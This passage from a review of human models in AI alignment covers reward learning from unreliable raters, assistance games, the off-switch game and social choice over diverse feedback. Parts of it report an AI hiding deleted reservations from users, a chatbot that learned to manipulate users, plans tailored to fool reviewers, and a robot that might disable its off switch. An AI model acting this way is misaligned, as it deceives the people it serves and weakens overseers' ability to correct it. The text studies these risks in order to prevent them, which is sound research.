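Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers might avoid the problem by restricting the set of possible reward functions, as long as the true one remains in it. This is easy in Lunar Lander, where everyone knows that the player is trying to reach a pad, but for human values in general, deciding what people could not possibly want requires a normative assumption. In the Boltzmann model, however, any mistake about one person's rationality coefficient is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Research on consistent biases such as impatience therefore looks more valuable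 than precisely measuring how noisy one person's choices are.

### Building better models

Noise matters more when developers combine feedback from many raters, some more reliable than others. Raters may lack the knowledge or time to check an answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a paper by Singhal and colleagues at the 2024 workshop, proposed adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well each rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

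A simple adjustment of this kind would give each comparison its own rationality coefficient, set lower when the rater knows little about the subject. If well-informed raters have judged similar answers, their comparisons would then count for more. But if all the raters lean the same way, the adjustment can backfire. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred agreement, a coefficient of 0.5 would double agreement's reward advantage from 0.405 to 0.81, because the algorithm would treat the same votes as coming from noisier raters with a stronger preference. Developers therefore also need to know which way unreliable raters lean.

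*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with raters who see only part of what happened. In an early experiment, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to have grasped a ball but was only in front of it. An algorithm that is given the raters' beliefs can attribute their approval to grasping the ball, and train the robot to do that.

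Lang and Forré describe each event by its features and assume that feedback adds up the rewards of the features that the rater believes are present. In the restaurant example, an AI sometimes deletes another customer's reservation to book a table. The user scores an ordinary booking at 1 and a booking at −4 when they notice a deletion. A booking is therefore worth 1 and a deletion −5, so the algorithm can subtract 5 even for deletions that the user missed. If the user never notices a deletion, the algorithm cannot learn from their feedback how bad deletions are. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that feedback is enough to determine the value of every possible event if each event's features are a weighted sum of the features that raters believe they see in various records.

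The work is purely theoretical, and the algorithm would need information about both what happened and what the rater believed. Lang and Forré propose getting this information from the internal representations of a large AI model. To reproduce a rater's blind spots, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Lang and Forré also suggest a simpler approach for cases where what the rater saw leaves out information that even a very capable AI could not recover from it. Developers would train the reward model only on what the rater saw, then use it to score the full record.

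### What language models already know

Language models have learned a great deal about people from human writing, so they may not need a better human model to know what people want. Dragan recalled worrying around 2015 that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards, not knowing that anyone valued it. By 2024, she said, Google's Gemini knew that the owner would probably care. If ignorance is no longer the main obstacle, the value-learning argument is weaker.

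Dragan replies that the difficulty now is making this knowledge the training target. She thinks asking the model what people want is a promising way to do this, but its answers were unstable in 2024. In her example, the question is whether to make people merely think they are happy when improving their lives is hard and costly. The model said no when asked for yes or no and an explanation, but yes when asked only for yes or no. Later models may be more consistent, but developers would still need human judgement to check whether a consistent answer was right.

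A language model might also supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour cannot, since people often write about which choices they consider mistakes. But Mindermann and Armstrong warn that these judgements differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. Because the judgements vary, someone would still have to decide which ones to use.

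### Whether human models would help an AI manipulate people

An accurate human model could also make an AI more dangerous. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that a system able to predict people's mistakes is close to one that can exploit them. The system's work would also be harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network without modelling people. If the plan looks good to reviewers, that is fair evidence that it is good. If the AI has a model of the reviewers, their approval is weaker evidence, because the AI may have fitted the plan to their judgement. Programming errors could be worse too, because an AI with an accurate account of human values and one misplaced minus sign would pursue what people most want to avoid.

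The chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained lends some support to this worry, although it learned to manipulate users without being given a separate model of them. Systems trained on human writing can now hardly avoid modelling people. Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard their own arguments as decisive. They also acknowledge that it is hard to specify useful tasks without modelling people, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

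Developers can also use a model of raters to interpret feedback without giving that model to the AI they are training. In the booking example, a model that identifies what the user failed to notice lets developers penalise hidden deletions, so the AI gains less by deceiving the user. The separation between the rater model and the AI would be weaker if developers built the rater model from the same language model they were training.

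## What cooperation with people requires of a human model

An AI that works with a person can use a human model to infer what the person wants or to predict what they will do next. Two cooks making soup together both know the goal, but each has to predict whether the other is about to fetch a plate. Someone buying a present for a friend only has to infer what the friend would like.

Developers can check a prediction of someone's behaviour against what the person then does, but they can't check an inferred preference this way, because opposite values can produce the same behaviour. A model can therefore predict a person well enough for a robot to share a kitchen with them and still be a poor guide to what they want.

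### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its standard definition. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a, b) for the chance of moving from state s to s′ when the person does a and the robot does b;
- a set of possible goals θ, of which only the person sees the true one;
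- a reward R(s, a, b; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ). The robot learns to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. If the person wants coffee, for example, the robot learns to bring them coffee.

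Fitting a reward model first and optimising it afterwards splits this game into two phases. The robot learns only in the first, so it cannot ask questions later. The usual methods also assume that the person acts in the first phase as if no robot were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a sensible person would not. Suppose someone values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51. They make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

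Because the shared reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their approval, the robot gains nothing by misleading them. But the robot never sees that goal directly, so it can still be wrong about the goal if its model of the person is wrong.

### When to defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

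Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and stopping is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Asking is better than acting without asking when e is below 0.4, which is the chance that the action is bad. An assistant that believes e is 0.5 values asking at only 1, so it acts without asking and gets 2. If e is really 0.1, asking would have been worth 5, so the assistant loses 3 by having the wrong model of the person. The opposite mistake loses less in this example, because an assistant that believes e is 0.1 when it is 0.5 asks and gets 1 instead of 2.

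A mistaken rationality coefficient only rescales the reward inferred from one person's choices, but it can do more harm in cooperation. A Boltzmann-rational person has a coefficient of about 0.22 when e = 0.1 and 0 when e = 0.5, and confusing the two changes what the assistant does.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative:

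σ² × (average slope of the person's approval) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A confident robot with an unreliable supervisor has little reason to wait for approval, and sometimes it should not. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

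Developers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The formula above also leaves out other ways the robot could learn about the goal. If it has any, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

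Later work relaxed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and describes the normal and Boltzmann assumptions as typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied several kinds of bounded rationality and again found that an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's values.

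### Literal and pedagogic partners

The person with the paperclips was teaching the robot, but other people just do the task, and a robot may not know which kind of person it is watching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal and pedagogic if they choose actions that reveal it. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

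Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, therefore lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to 0. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false, whereas a literal robot watching a pedagogic person only learns less than it could have.

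Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where both players share the payoff. Writing U(person, robot) for that payoff,

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

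They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would study their route. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with literal people. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model described only 70% of those teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating this mixture cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which was not enough to explain the result, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

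A model that predicts people's actions better does not necessarily infer their goals better. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, a person with goal 1 did x twice and y once, and a person with goal 2 did y twice and z four times. One model has exactly these frequencies. A second wrongly gives y a two-thirds probability under goal 2, which makes the recorded actions a quarter as probable as they are under the first model. Both models identify the goal from x or z, so they differ only on the three y's. For each y, the accurate model gives the two goals equal probability, so the joint probability it assigns to the true goals is 1/8, or 0.125. The inaccurate model makes goal 2 twice as probable as goal 1, which gives 4/27, or 0.148. The inaccurate model does better because both models start by treating the goals as equally likely, when goal 2 is twice as common in the data, and its error partly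 compensates for that. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would do better.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend pedagogic robots in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives the wide shape a 20% probability. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises this probability only to 1/3, since someone building the tall shape might do the same. It then puts its own block on top, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Having the robot assume that the person is more rational does not help.

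A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, because that would make the goal clear even to a literal robot. So it infers that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal that the person can give without losing anything. The reasoning also takes little computation.

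They argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their example only partly supports this. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic | 80% | 100% |

A literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. This robot does better only if more than half of people signal their goals. The proof also assumes almost perfectly rational players, and the test involved no real people.

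### Assistants that learn to help

Most assistance games are much harder to solve. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of simple policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's goal can change each round and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. It gives fast algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP. However, the guarantee depends on a demanding human model, in which the person also follows a prescribed algorithm.

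*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with real people. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. In AssistanceZero, one part of a neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

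The researchers compared several models of the builder, using recordings of five people:

| Model of the builder | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

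Assistants trained with either of the first two models did worst when paired with other simulated builders. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning made predictions slightly worse but generally produced better assistants. A model's accuracy in predicting the next action is therefore an incomplete test of how useful it is for training assistants.

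In the human study, 16 people each built a house alone and with three assistants. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate that expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but not that they beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single move in isolation. The blueprint also supplied the true reward during training. For chatbots, they suggest using a language model to evaluate the whole conversation, given a description of the user's task. Developers would then depend on that model's criteria for success.

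### Predicting a partner's next move

In Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to study teamwork, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Both know the goal, so the difficulty is coordination. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves coordinated poorly with people, and that agents trained with a model learned from human play did better.

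*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a successor to this work, describes an agent that explicitly predicts its partner's behaviour and chooses its action accordingly. If a soup is ready and the person seems about to deliver it, the agent starts on the next one. With human partners, the agent scored higher on average than a version without prediction on all five kitchen layouts, though not every difference was statistically significant.

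Developers can also prepare an agent to work with people by training it with many different imperfect partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that this helped in a study with 40 people. The agents still generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience of the game.

### When people disagree

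A chatbot trained on many people's ratings may have no single goal to infer, unlike an assistant for one person. Suppose 55% of choices favour answer A over answer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A an advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, whether everyone slightly prefers A or 55% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. If the two answers start out equally likely, ideal training at β = 10 produces A 88% of the time. Hardly anyone minds if everyone slightly prefers A, but if people are split, nearly half of them usually get an answer they would never choose.

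One comparison per person cannot distinguish firm views from slight leanings. Asking each person the same question twice could, since people with firm views would always repeat their answer, while people with a slight leaning would do so only about half the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that under certain conditions two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Response times may also show how strongly people feel.

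Developers would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for drawing on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. One result from that theory is that Bradley-Terry already acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones that divide them.

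The Borda rule also has a known weakness: adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer ranks first. Suppose the 55–45 split is firm, and developers add a near-copy of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A beats each of its rivals 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, an average of 72.5%, so B now ranks first although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must first decide what counts as close.

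Another response is to drop the single reward. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, which here means giving each answer a third of the time. When each person supplies one comparison, it also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare. But it does not protect minorities. In the 55–45 split, A beats B, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method gives A every time.

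The choice of rule also depends on values that the ratings do not contain. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, the totals are equal. Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first.

Developers can avoid some of these choices by personalising the system, for instance by learning how much weight each user gives to a shared set of qualities. This suits matters such as tone, where one user's preference need not affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also cannot settle disagreements about how a chatbot should treat third parties, such as whether it should help a user write a damaging message about someone else.
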